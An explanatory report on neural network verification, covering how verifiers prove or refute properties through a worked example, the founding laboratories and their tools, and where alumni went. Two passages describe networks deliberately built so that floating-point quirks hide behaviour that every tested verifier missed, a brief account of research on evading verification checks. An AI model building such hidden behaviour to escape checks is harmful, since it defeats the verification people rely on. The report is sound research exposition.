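# Academic lineages and career paths of neural network verification researchers

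## What does a neural network verifier do, and what know-how does a researcher carry to a new post?

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a rule, and tries either to prove that the network obeys the rule for every input in a given set or to find an input that breaks it. On hard problems it may run out of time and do neither. Research on verifiers belongs to a branch of computer science called neural network verification. The field grew out of formal methods, the study of mathematical proofs about software and hardware, and took its subject matter from machine learning.

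Testing cannot replace verification, because a test tries a finite number of inputs and the set being verified usually contains infinitely many. Image classifiers that are very accurate in tests can also change their answers when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported this in a well-known paper, which Cordeiro et al. (2025) cite in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

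A fairly small number of research groups published the field's first widely used methods and tools, roughly between 2010 and 2019. This report calls these groups the founding laboratories. Their alumni are the former doctoral students and postdocs who published on verification while they were there. Some alumni have since started university groups or joined companies, and a few have joined AI safety organizations. Whether the field's methods spread because these people moved depends partly on how much of the know-how can be learned from papers.

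### A network and a rule for it

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Most verification methods assume the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

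y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

For x below 0, both units give zero, so y = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit is active, and y = x. Above 0.5, both are active, and y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The graph is flat until x = 0, rises to a peak of y = 0.5 at x = 0.5, and then falls.

A specification is a mathematical statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) write it as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For the tent network, the precondition could be that x lies between −1 and 1, and the postcondition that y ≤ 0.6. The graph shows that this specification holds. A network with thousands of inputs and a million units has no graph to read, so the verifier has to calculate whether the specification holds.

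Much of the field's work concerns local robustness, a specification that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. For an image classifier, the precondition covers every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most some small amount. The postcondition requires the correct class to score higher than all the others. Each proof covers only the images near one photograph, so every photograph needs its own proof. Global properties, which do not depend on a chosen input, give stronger guarantees, but Singh and colleagues note that they are difficult to write down for images and text, where a single input feature has no clear meaning.

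A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property is true or false. A sound but incomplete verifier can return "unknown" for a true property, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Some papers define these terms differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, even though failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the property.

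Complete verification can be slow because each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Verifying robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. For arbitrary networks and properties, the problem is undecidable, which means no program can settle every case. In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit.

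### Three attempts at one proof

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, is the method that takes the least computation. It computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a network's values layer by layer. The input x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. Similarly, x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5]. Combining the largest value of the first unit with the smallest value of the second gives y ≤ 1 − 2·0 = 1. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.6.

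The calculation went wrong by forgetting that both units receive the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1, and there the second unit equals 0.5, not 0. Linear relaxation keeps track of this dependence. It replaces each nonlinear unit by straight lines that enclose it, so that every bound remains an expression in x. Over [−1, 1], the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) lies above the first unit, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second unit enters the formula with a minus sign, so an upper limit on y requires a lower limit on that unit. Any line a(x − 0.5) with slope a between 0 and 1 will do. Substituting both lines gives

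y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2a(x − 0.5) = (1/2 − 2a)x + 1/2 + a.

A straight line is highest at one end of its range. This one equals 1 − a at x = 1 and 3a at x = −1, so the guaranteed limit on y is the larger of the two. That limit is lowest when the two values are equal, at a = 1/4, which gives y ≤ 0.75. This improves on 1, but no choice of slope proves the specification.

The remaining option is to split the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit equals x and needs no relaxation, so y ≤ x − 2a(x − 0.5). This bound is a line that equals a at x = 0 and 1 − a at x = 1, so choosing a = 1/2 gives y ≤ 0.5. The two cases cover every input and both satisfy y ≤ 0.6, which completes the proof.

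Branch-and-bound algorithms split a problem into cases, bound each one, and split again only the cases that remain undecided. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that a single family of such algorithms contained earlier verification methods as special cases, including some that took ideas from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which are programs that decide logical formulas containing arithmetic. Singh and colleagues describe the same bounding calculations in the language of abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of values, represented by simple shapes such as intervals or regions between sloping lines. A researcher trained in one of these traditions has to learn the terms of another before reading its papers, although much of the arithmetic is the same.

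### Know-how that is hard to learn from a paper

Everything in the example so far is in textbooks or published articles. Researchers need judgment to make the choices, beginning with the slope a. The table gives the upper limit on y for four slopes, first over the whole range and then over the right half after the split at x = 0.

| Slope a | Limit on y, x from −1 to 1 | Limit on y, x from 0 to 1 |
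|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

All eight limits are sound, but only one proves y ≤ 0.6. A slope of 1 over the whole range gives a limit three times as large as the limit from plain interval arithmetic. A slope of 1/4 is best before the split but fails to prove y ≤ 0.6 after it, so a program that keeps its original slopes will not finish this proof with this split.

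Singh and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb for choosing between slopes 0 and 1, which is to take whichever leaves the smaller area between the enclosing lines. For the second unit over the whole range, slope 0 leaves an area of 0.5 and slope 1 leaves 1.5, so the rule selects 0 and gives y ≤ 1, which is no better than intervals. Another formula sets the slope to u/(u − l), where u and l are the unit's upper and lower input limits. In the example this gives 0.5/2 = 1/4 before the split and 0.5/1 = 1/2 after it, the best choice both times. This is partly luck, because the formula is applied to one unit at a time and doesn't use the specification. A more recent approach, α-CROWN, tunes all the slopes in the network together by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. The tuning needs its own settings, such as how many steps are worth the computing time.

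The verifier must also choose what to split. The split at x = 0 both halved the input range and fixed the state of the first unit. In larger networks these are separate operations, and a verifier can split on inputs or on units. Suppose it had split the tent network on the second unit, at x = 0.5. On the left the second unit is zero and y = ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5. On the right both units are active and y = 1 − x ≤ 0.5. This completes the proof with any choice of slope. A split at x = −0.5 settles only the left part, which was not in doubt, and leaves a limit of about 0.67 on the right even with the best slope, so the verifier has to split again.

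A poor split adds only one extra case when there are two units, but with thousands of undecided units, each poor choice can double the remaining work without tightening any limit that matters. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), a verifier's scalability depends critically on the rule for choosing the next unit to split. In 2020, Bunel and colleagues reported that one such rule, splitting on ReLU units, let them handle image networks with many inputs on which earlier methods often failed. Researchers were still publishing new rules six years later, which suggests that they have not settled on one.

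Some errors are harder to notice because the program appears to work. Branch-and-bound can keep splitting until every unit is fixed, which leaves no unit to approximate. *Fast and Complete* (2020) warns that the search can still be incomplete, even when the limits are sound and the program considers every case. The tent network can illustrate one way this happens. If the verifier splits on both units, one of the four cases has the first unit inactive (x ≤ 0) and the second active (x ≥ 0.5), which no input satisfies. A program that fixes the two units but does not narrow the range of x will compute y = 0 − 2(x − 0.5) and report a limit of 3, at x = −1. With no unit left to split, the program cannot improve this limit, even though the case is impossible. Narrowing the range is easy in one dimension, but in a deep network a condition on a hidden unit does not translate into a simple range for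 the inputs, so the verifier has to carry the condition through the calculation by other means, such as linear programming or Lagrange multipliers.

A verifier's speed depends on hardware as much as on mathematics. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, can process tens of thousands of cases simultaneously on a graphics processor (GPU). An exact solver may give a tighter limit for each case, but a method that computes looser limits in bulk can work better, because the lines fit more closely as the cases shrink. To benefit, a programmer has to arrange the cases so that the GPU performs the same operations on all of them, and adjust the number per batch to the size of the network. Few doctoral programs in logic or program analysis teach these ordinary engineering skills.

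Rounding is another source of error, because computers store most numbers approximately and the order of operations can affect the result. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The specification y ≤ 0.6 leaves a margin above the true maximum of 0.5. The specification y ≤ 0.5 is also true but leaves no margin, so an error in the last digit could reverse the verdict. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used numerical error to find inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks that led an incomplete verifier to wrong results.

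Szász and colleagues went further, arguing that even a verifier with perfect arithmetic could produce a proof that doesn't hold for the network running on a particular machine, because the proof is about an ideal network with exact numbers. They constructed networks whose behavior depends on the precision or the order of operations, and all the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behavior. These networks were deliberately malicious, so the result does not mean that proofs about ordinary networks usually fail, but it does mean that "sound" in most papers refers to the mathematical model.

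The organizers of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these programs, have had to write rules about the same issue. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns its points but no longer counts as evidence against another team's proof.

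The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how much this know-how adds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation, with and without tuned slopes. It computes limits with the same public code library as α,β-CROWN, but does no splitting. In the main track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and SuperSimple proved 544. Part of the gap may come from networks that SuperSimple could not process, since it counted as a participant on only 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. Even so, a newcomer with the published library and a short script obtained about a quarter as many proofs as the leader, and the rest required splitting, further refinements and careful configuration. Kaulen says he entered a simple verifier partly because the best ones are difficult to configure.

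The same competition also provides the best evidence that such know-how can now spread without a person carrying it. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second with a score of 2,278.6, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN. It combines bound propagation, tuned slopes and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. The team included Stanley Bak, who had earlier written a verifier called nnenum and could judge the results, so Vibecheck doesn't show that anyone could have built such a tool. Still, the argument that methods spread because researchers moved is stronger for the years before AI programming tools existed than for 2026.

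### The posts that researchers move between

A doctoral student typically spends four to six years learning to do research under a supervisor, who usually shapes the topic and often pays the student from a grant. A postdoc has a doctorate and works in someone else's laboratory for a limited period, commonly one to three years. A faculty member, such as an assistant professor, can lead a group, apply for grants and recruit doctoral students. Faculty posts matter most for spreading a method, because a professor can teach a skill such as choosing splits to a new student every year or two, while a postdoc with that skill can improve one project. Company posts vary more, and some employers publish little of their researchers' work.

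### Two senses of alignment

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. In the strict sense, alignment research studies whether training has given a system goals other than the intended ones, how anyone could find out, and how to correct them. Many people also use the word loosely for any safety work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, such as preventing a model from answering dangerous requests or testing whether a cleverly worded prompt gets past its refusals. The number of alumni who took up alignment can change considerably with the definition, so any count has to come with its definition.

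Ordinary verification does not meet the strict definition. Someone chooses the limit in y ≤ 0.6 before the proof begins, and the proof does not test whether that limit is right. Some work on language is harder to place. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, safeNLP, contains two small text classifiers with 128 hidden units each. One is for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other is for medical queries. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region built around reworded versions of a sentence. The benchmark's proposers suggest that verified classifiers like these could act as filters for larger language systems. A generous version of the loose count might include a researcher who moved from image robustness to this problem, but a strict count would not.

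### What career records can and cannot establish

The evidence about careers comes from public laboratory pages, CVs, papers and competition reports. A laboratory page can remain unchanged for years after a student leaves, so it is reliable evidence of a position only as of the page's date, if it has one. Papers are dated more reliably, but an affiliation line shows only where a researcher was at one time. For example, the monograph by Singh and colleagues lists Jacob Laurel at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2025 and his seven co-authors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC). This does not show whether he had just moved or was still there a year later.

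Competition reports are unusually useful because they list teams by name every year, but they need careful reading. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, the table of participants credits α,β-CROWN to UIUC, UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen, while the team's own entry places all of its current members at UIUC. Both may be accurate if the table includes the affiliations of earlier contributors, but they would give quite different pictures of where people in the field work. Haoze Wu, a co-author of the report, is affiliated with both Amherst College and VMware Research, so anyone comparing the numbers of researchers in academia and industry has to count him twice or choose one affiliation. David Shriver, who entered a verifier called Agate, is listed as unaffiliated, so a search limited to university and company pages would probably miss his current work.

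Selection bias in alumni lists is a more serious problem than stale dates. Laboratories have good reason to advertise former students who became professors or joined famous companies, but much less reason to track those who left research, who may have no public page. Percentages based on these lists therefore tend to overstate how many people stayed in the field, and nobody can calculate the size of the error from the lists alone. Company careers add a bias in the other direction, because an engineer who uses bound propagation every day but publishes nothing will appear to have given it up.

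Unless a person has publicly stated a reason for moving, these records show only where they went and when. A change of topic from verification to language models could equally reflect a considered view about AI risk or a job offer in the right city.

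## Which laboratories founded the field, and what did each teach its students?

Eight university groups published most of the field's first widely used tools between 2017 and 2019. The papers that their leaders and students wrote together show which problems each group chose and what it counted as success. Those choices usually followed the discipline the group came from. No public record shows what the leaders told students in supervision meetings.

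### A forerunner in Genoa

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa built a verifier called NeVer in 2010. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* describes their test case, an industrial robot arm. A network with three hidden neurons predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis from the angles of its six joints. The positions in all 141 training examples lay within 0.35 meters of the center, and Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that the network would never predict a position outside that range.

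The neurons used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes. Its slope never exceeds 1/4, so over an interval of width p it rises by at most p/4, and a box of width p and height p/4 encloses that part of the curve. A solver called HySAT then searched for an input that broke the limit in the boxed version of the network. If there was none, the real network was safe. If HySAT found one, NeVer tested it on the real network. If it was a false alarm, NeVer made the boxes slightly narrower and started again.

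NeVer proved in about six seconds that predictions stayed within 0.575 meters, but it found real violations of a 0.55-meter limit, so the desired range did not hold. More precise checks took much longer. For an easy limit of 0.65 meters, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5 and about 27 hours with boxes of width 0.005. Adding the false alarms to the training data and retraining the network brought the provable range down to 0.45 meters.

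This small project combined abstract interpretation with a constraint solver, two approaches that later laboratories developed as rivals. It had few immediate successors. Six years later, a blogger searched the software verification literature for work on verifying neural networks, and the Genoa paper was the first they found (decomposition.al, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, 2016).

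### The founding laboratories

The table gives affiliations as of each tool's publication. Most of the papers list authors without their ranks, so "junior authors" means the main co-authors who did not lead a research group.

| Laboratory and leaders | Parent discipline | First tools | Junior authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford: Clark Barrett, David Dill, Mykel Kochenderfer | SMT solving, with aerospace engineering | Reluplex (2017) | Guy Katz, Kyle Julian |
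| Oxford: Marta Kwiatkowska | Model checking | DLV (2017) | Xiaowei Huang, Sen Wang, Min Wu |
| Imperial College London: Alessio Lomuscio | Verification of multi-agent systems | NSVerify (2018) | Lalit Maganti, Michael Akintunde |
| MIT: Russ Tedrake | Robotics and optimization | MIPVerify (2017) | Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao |
| Carnegie Mellon: Zico Kolter | Machine learning and convex optimization | Certificates from convex relaxation (2017) | Eric Wong |
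| ETH Zurich: Martin Vechev, Markus Püschel | Program analysis | AI2 (2018), DeepZ (2018), DeepPoly (2019) | Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Gagandeep Singh, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Petar Tsankov |
| Columbia: Suman Jana, Junfeng Yang | Computer security | ReluVal (2018), Neurify (2018) | Shiqi Wang, Kexin Pei, Justin Whitehouse |
| Vanderbilt: Taylor Johnson | Control systems | Star sets (2019), in the tool NNV | Hoang-Dung Tran, Weiming Xiang, Diego Manzanas Lopez |

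### Stanford: a solver for an aircraft problem

Stanford's problem came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore explored replacing the table with neural networks. The Stanford team verified a version with 45 networks, which together took up less than three megabytes.

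Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier form of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests did not prove it safe.

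*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended simplex, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. The algorithm adjusts one variable at a time to bring another back within its limits. It stops when every variable is within its limits, which is a solution, or when it finds a variable that no permitted change can bring within its limits, which proves that no solution exists.

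Splitting all 300 ReLU units into their two cases could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so Reluplex delays the splitting. It represents each unit by an input b and an output f, and temporarily lets f differ from max(0, b), just as simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds.

The tent network from the previous section, where y = f₁ − 2f₂, b₁ = x and b₂ = x − 0.5, illustrates this. To prove y ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1, the solver looks for an x in that range with y ≥ 0.6. Suppose it starts at x = 0, where y = 0 is too small, and raises f₁ to 0.6. Now f₁ no longer matches b₁, so the solver raises b₁ and x to 0.6. This makes b₂ = 0.1, so f₂ has to rise to 0.1, and y falls to 0.4. Raising f₁ and x to 0.8 brings y back to 0.6, but then f₂ has to rise to 0.3 and y drops to 0.2, so each repair makes the next one larger.

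Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Suppose it splits on the second unit. This is the earlier split at x = 0.5, which limits y to 0.5 in both cases, so the specification holds and the solver never has to split on the first unit. If the question had been whether y can reach 0.4, the first repair would have found the answer at x = 0.4 without any split.

Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the units in the ACAS Xu networks, because tighter bounds then settled the rest. They also borrowed conflict analysis from logic solvers. When an early split causes a contradiction, the program can undo that split and everything after it at once instead of one step at a time.

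"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, answered three. Of four general SMT solvers, two answered two questions each and two answered none.

Realistic properties took much longer. One property requires the networks never to report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and moving toward them. Proving it for 42 networks took about eight hours in total. Another property took 50 hours for a single network, and a third timed out. For one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Dedicated tools had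 previously handled only about 10 to 20 hidden units, so handling 300 was a large advance.

Students in this group learned to start with a requirement that engineers cared about and to look for a definite answer, even if it took days. The team gave rounding a lower priority. It used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, checked the accumulated error at intervals, and acknowledged that these checks did not guarantee soundness.

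### ETH Zurich: a network as a program

Vechev's group came from program analysis. In 2017, Singh, Püschel and Vechev published a faster way to calculate with polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, when analyzing ordinary software. The group then treated neural networks as programs and analyzed them with abstract interpretation, which computes a shape containing every possible output and checks whether the whole shape is acceptable. Reluplex instead searches for one bad input.

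*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares three shapes drawn around the same four points in a plane. The smallest box contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, the zonotope (a symmetrical shape that can have slanted sides) contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. Tighter shapes make it possible to prove more but take longer to compute. At each ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape where the unit's input is zero, processes the two parts separately, and encloses the results in a new shape.

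AI2 could handle convolutional networks, the usual design for images at the time, with up to 53,000 neurons. Reluplex did not support them, although *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for such networks, later built on its algorithm. Gehr and colleagues compared the two tools on simpler classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing an hour per property. On a network with 1,200 hidden units, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties and Reluplex proved 3. With 1,800 units, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none.

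These results show that AI2 was much better at proving robustness for larger image networks, but not that it was a better verifier for every purpose. Reluplex found counterexamples for some properties of the largest network. AI2 is incomplete, so when it fails to prove a property, a user cannot tell whether the network violates the property or the analysis is too imprecise to prove it.

AI2 relied on shapes that mathematicians and program analysts had designed for other purposes. After DeepZ, an improved zonotope method, the group's next major step was DeepPoly, which used a shape designed for neural networks. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) represents the network as a program without loops, in which each line assigns one variable, such as x₃ ← x₁ + x₂ and later x₅ ← max(0, x₃). For each variable, DeepPoly stores one lower and one upper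 linear bound in terms of earlier variables, along with a numerical lower and upper bound. To calculate the numerical bounds, it substitutes the linear expressions backward, line by line, until only the inputs remain.

Their worked example shows why the expressions matter. A small network produces two scores, and the user wants a proof that the first is always larger. DeepPoly computes a range of 1 to 5.5 for the first score and 0 to 2 for the second. These ranges overlap, so they aren't enough for the proof. DeepPoly also records that the first score is x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and the second is x₁₀. Subtracting these expressions before substituting numbers cancels x₁₀ and leaves x₉ + 1, which is at least 1, so the first score is always larger.

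An exact triangle around an undecided ReLU has two lower edges. DeepPoly keeps only one, because keeping both could double the number of expressions for each variable that enters a sum. It chooses the edge that gives the smaller area, but the resulting relaxation was too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6 for the tent network, a bound that Reluplex proves after one split.

Giving up an exact answer makes it possible to verify larger networks. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepPoly proved robustness for 97% of the images tested, in an average of 400 seconds. DeepZ proved the same share in 133 seconds, so the new shape was not always an improvement. It helped more with larger changes to the image. On a network with about 34,700 units, and with the largest changes tested, DeepPoly proved 43% of the properties and DeepZ proved 37%. DeepPoly could also prove that a network gave the same answer when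 someone rotated an image, by dividing the range of angles into small pieces and checking each one.

Program analysts usually expect a proof to cover the arithmetic the computer actually performs. Singh and colleagues made DeepPoly account for rounding, and criticized both Reluplex and Fast-Lin, a forerunner of CROWN, for not guaranteeing soundness under floating-point arithmetic. Designing a shape, proving its rules sound and measuring the gain also suited a doctoral project. Singh's slides *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, from his time as a doctoral student, list six of the group's papers from 2018 and 2019, at conferences on security, programming languages and machine learning.

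### Columbia: the other aircraft as an attacker

The Columbia group worked on computer security and used the same ACAS Xu networks as the Stanford group. Katz and colleagues call the other aircraft an intruder, as aviation engineers do. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) instead describes an attacker who can choose any speed from 0 to 500 miles per hour and will approach at the angle where the network gives the wrong advice. Their tool, ReluVal, reports "secure" or "insecure." Both groups ask the same mathematical question, but a security researcher assumes that someone will look for the rare bad input, so a low probability of failure is little reassurance.

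ReluVal uses interval arithmetic and carries linear expressions forward where it can. In the paper's example, the distance x to the intruder lies between 4 and 6 and the approach angle y between 1 and 5. Two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. Plain intervals give a range of 0 to 22, which is too wide to prove that the angle stays below 20. Subtracting the expressions themselves gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

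When a ReLU input could be either positive or negative, ReluVal replaces the expression with plain numbers. It makes up for this by halving the range of the network input that most influences the output and trying again. The halves are independent, so a computer can process them in parallel. Wang and colleagues reported that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It also proved in four hours a property that Reluplex had not settled after five days.

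This approach suited networks with five inputs, but an image of a handwritten digit has 784, and halving their ranges one at a time soon produces too many cases. Later in 2018 the same five researchers published Neurify, which relaxes undecided ReLUs so that it can keep linear expressions for them, and splits on units instead of inputs.

The Columbia group believed that ReluVal was the first system to use interval arithmetic to give formal guarantees about a neural network's security. Pulina and Tacchella had used intervals earlier, but they passed the result to a solver and wrote about safety instead of attacks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that ReluVal's interval analysis is close to abstract interpretation with intervals. Students at ETH and Columbia were therefore learning similar calculations under different names.

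### Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Imperial: verification as optimization

Kolter and Wong approached the problem from machine learning. By 2017, researchers had published many defenses against altered images, and others had quickly broken most of them. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) wanted to train a network whose robustness they could prove, whereas the Stanford team had checked existing networks.

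Wong and Kolter's method encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle. Finding the worst output that the triangles allow is a linear program, an optimization problem with only linear formulas. Solving one for every image and every wrong answer would take too long. But every linear program has a partner problem, its dual, and any values that satisfy the dual's constraints give a guaranteed limit on the original. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as the backward pass used in training, so one extra backward pass, with slopes fixed at u/(u − l), gives a guaranteed limit. The same formula happened to give the best slopes for the tent network.

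The limit is quick enough to compute during training that the network can learn to be easy to certify. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the Carnegie Mellon group trained a network whose test error no attack could push above 5.8%. A method that Raghunathan and colleagues developed at the same time could only guarantee an error of at most 35%. Students at Carnegie Mellon therefore learned that a verifier should be fast enough to run during training, and that it could be quite loose if training compensated.

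Researchers at MIT and Imperial kept the exact problem and gave it to a mixed-integer solver, a program for optimization problems in which some variables have to be whole numbers. A ReLU with input z between l and u and output f needs one switch a, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These constraints force f = z if a = 1 and f = 0 if a = 0. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the same triangle that Wong and Kolter used. The solver starts with these triangles and then branches on the switches, which is a form of branch-and-bound.

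Wong and Kolter thought it prohibitively difficult to scale such exact methods even to medium-sized networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's tool, MIPVerify, scaled further than they expected by calculating tight values of l and u before the solver started. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no switch, and tight limits identify more of these units. The gain was greatest for networks trained to be robust, which tend to have fewer units that need switches. MIPVerify could then determine exactly how many test images were open to attack, whereas a relaxation gives only an upper limit.

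Tedrake's group worked on robots, where planning a movement is often an optimization problem with some yes-or-no decisions, so its members were familiar with the mixed-integer formulation. Lomuscio's group at Imperial had long verified systems of interacting software agents. In 2017, Lomuscio and Maganti also used a mixed-integer encoding to determine which outputs a network could reach, and the group's NSVerify applied it to agents controlled by a network.

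### Vanderbilt and Oxford: sets of states

In a control system, a network's output changes the physical world, and the new state becomes the network's next input. A yes-or-no answer about one step is therefore not enough. An engineer needs the whole set of possible outputs, to use as the starting point for the next step. Johnson's group at Vanderbilt represented such sets as stars. A star is a center c, some direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear conditions on how far one may move along each:

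{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : the numbers α satisfy the conditions }.

A network's linear steps change only the star's center and vectors, so they are exact and take little computation. At an undecided ReLU, the star splits in two and each part gains a condition. For the tent network, the input is x = α with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. Splitting on both units leaves three stars. The output is 0 for α ≤ 0, α for α between 0 and 0.5, and 1 − α for α ≥ 0.5. Together they give the exact output set, from 0 to 0.5. The fourth case is impossible, and the verifier discards its star after a linear program shows that it is empty.

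The number of stars can grow exponentially, and the group also developed a faster version that encloses each ReLU's output in a single larger star. These sets are closely related to Columbia's expressions. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that ReluVal's lower and upper symbolic bounds each correspond to a star set.

Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford came from model checking, which examines every state a system can reach and is best suited to systems with finitely many states. Huang, Kwiatkowska, Wang and Wu replaced the infinite set of images near a photograph with a finite set, checked that the network gave all of them the same answer, and carried the procedure through the network layer by layer. The method had the advantage of not depending on ReLU or any other particular unit. Katz and colleagues objected that such a proof holds only if the finite set represents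 the infinite one, since an error could lie between the chosen points. Bunel and colleagues, in a separate group at Oxford, later published their branch-and-bound framework.

### What counted as a good problem

The influence of the parent disciplines shows most clearly in how different groups used the triangle relaxation of the ReLU. Rüdiger Ehlers used it in his 2017 solver, Planet, as one step in an exact search. Wong and Kolter wanted a certified classifier and accepted the triangle's looseness because they could train the network to compensate. The ETH group removed one of its edges to keep the analysis fast enough for large networks. The MIT group wanted an exact measurement, so it added binary variables to recover the exact answer.

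The laboratories' influence had limits, as shared test problems made the groups' work more alike within about two years. By 2018, ReluVal was using both the ACAS Xu networks and handwritten digits, and ETH's later *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* also supported both. AI2's main test, in which an attacker brightens parts of an image, came from an earlier paper by Pei, Yang, Jana and a colleague. Students also choose their supervisors, so some of what looks like training may be a preference the student already had.

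All eight groups did share the habit of taking the specification as given, and this mattered in one of Stanford's results. One property required that when the other aircraft was distant and slow, the networks should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested. Katz and colleagues later decided that this behavior was acceptable, explaining in one sentence that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The specification had been too strict, and no verifier could have discovered that.

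## Which alumni founded university groups, and what did they build there?

At least ten researchers who trained in neural network verification now lead university groups. Some still develop the method they learned from their advisers, while others have combined it with a rival method or moved mostly to other subjects. The table covers nine of them. Another, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, who co-wrote AI2, is at the Technion in Israel, according to an undated alumni list from ETH's SRI Lab.

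| Researcher | Training | University post | Main work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Katz | Stanford postdoc, 2016–2017, with Clark Barrett | Hebrew University of Jerusalem, from 2018 | Marabou, formal explanations |
| Changliu Liu | Stanford postdoc, 2018, in Mykel Kochenderfer's laboratory | Carnegie Mellon, from January 2019 | Robotics, verification toolboxes |
| Gagandeep Singh | ETH PhD, 2020, with Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev | Illinois, by 2021 | Abstract interpretation, language models |
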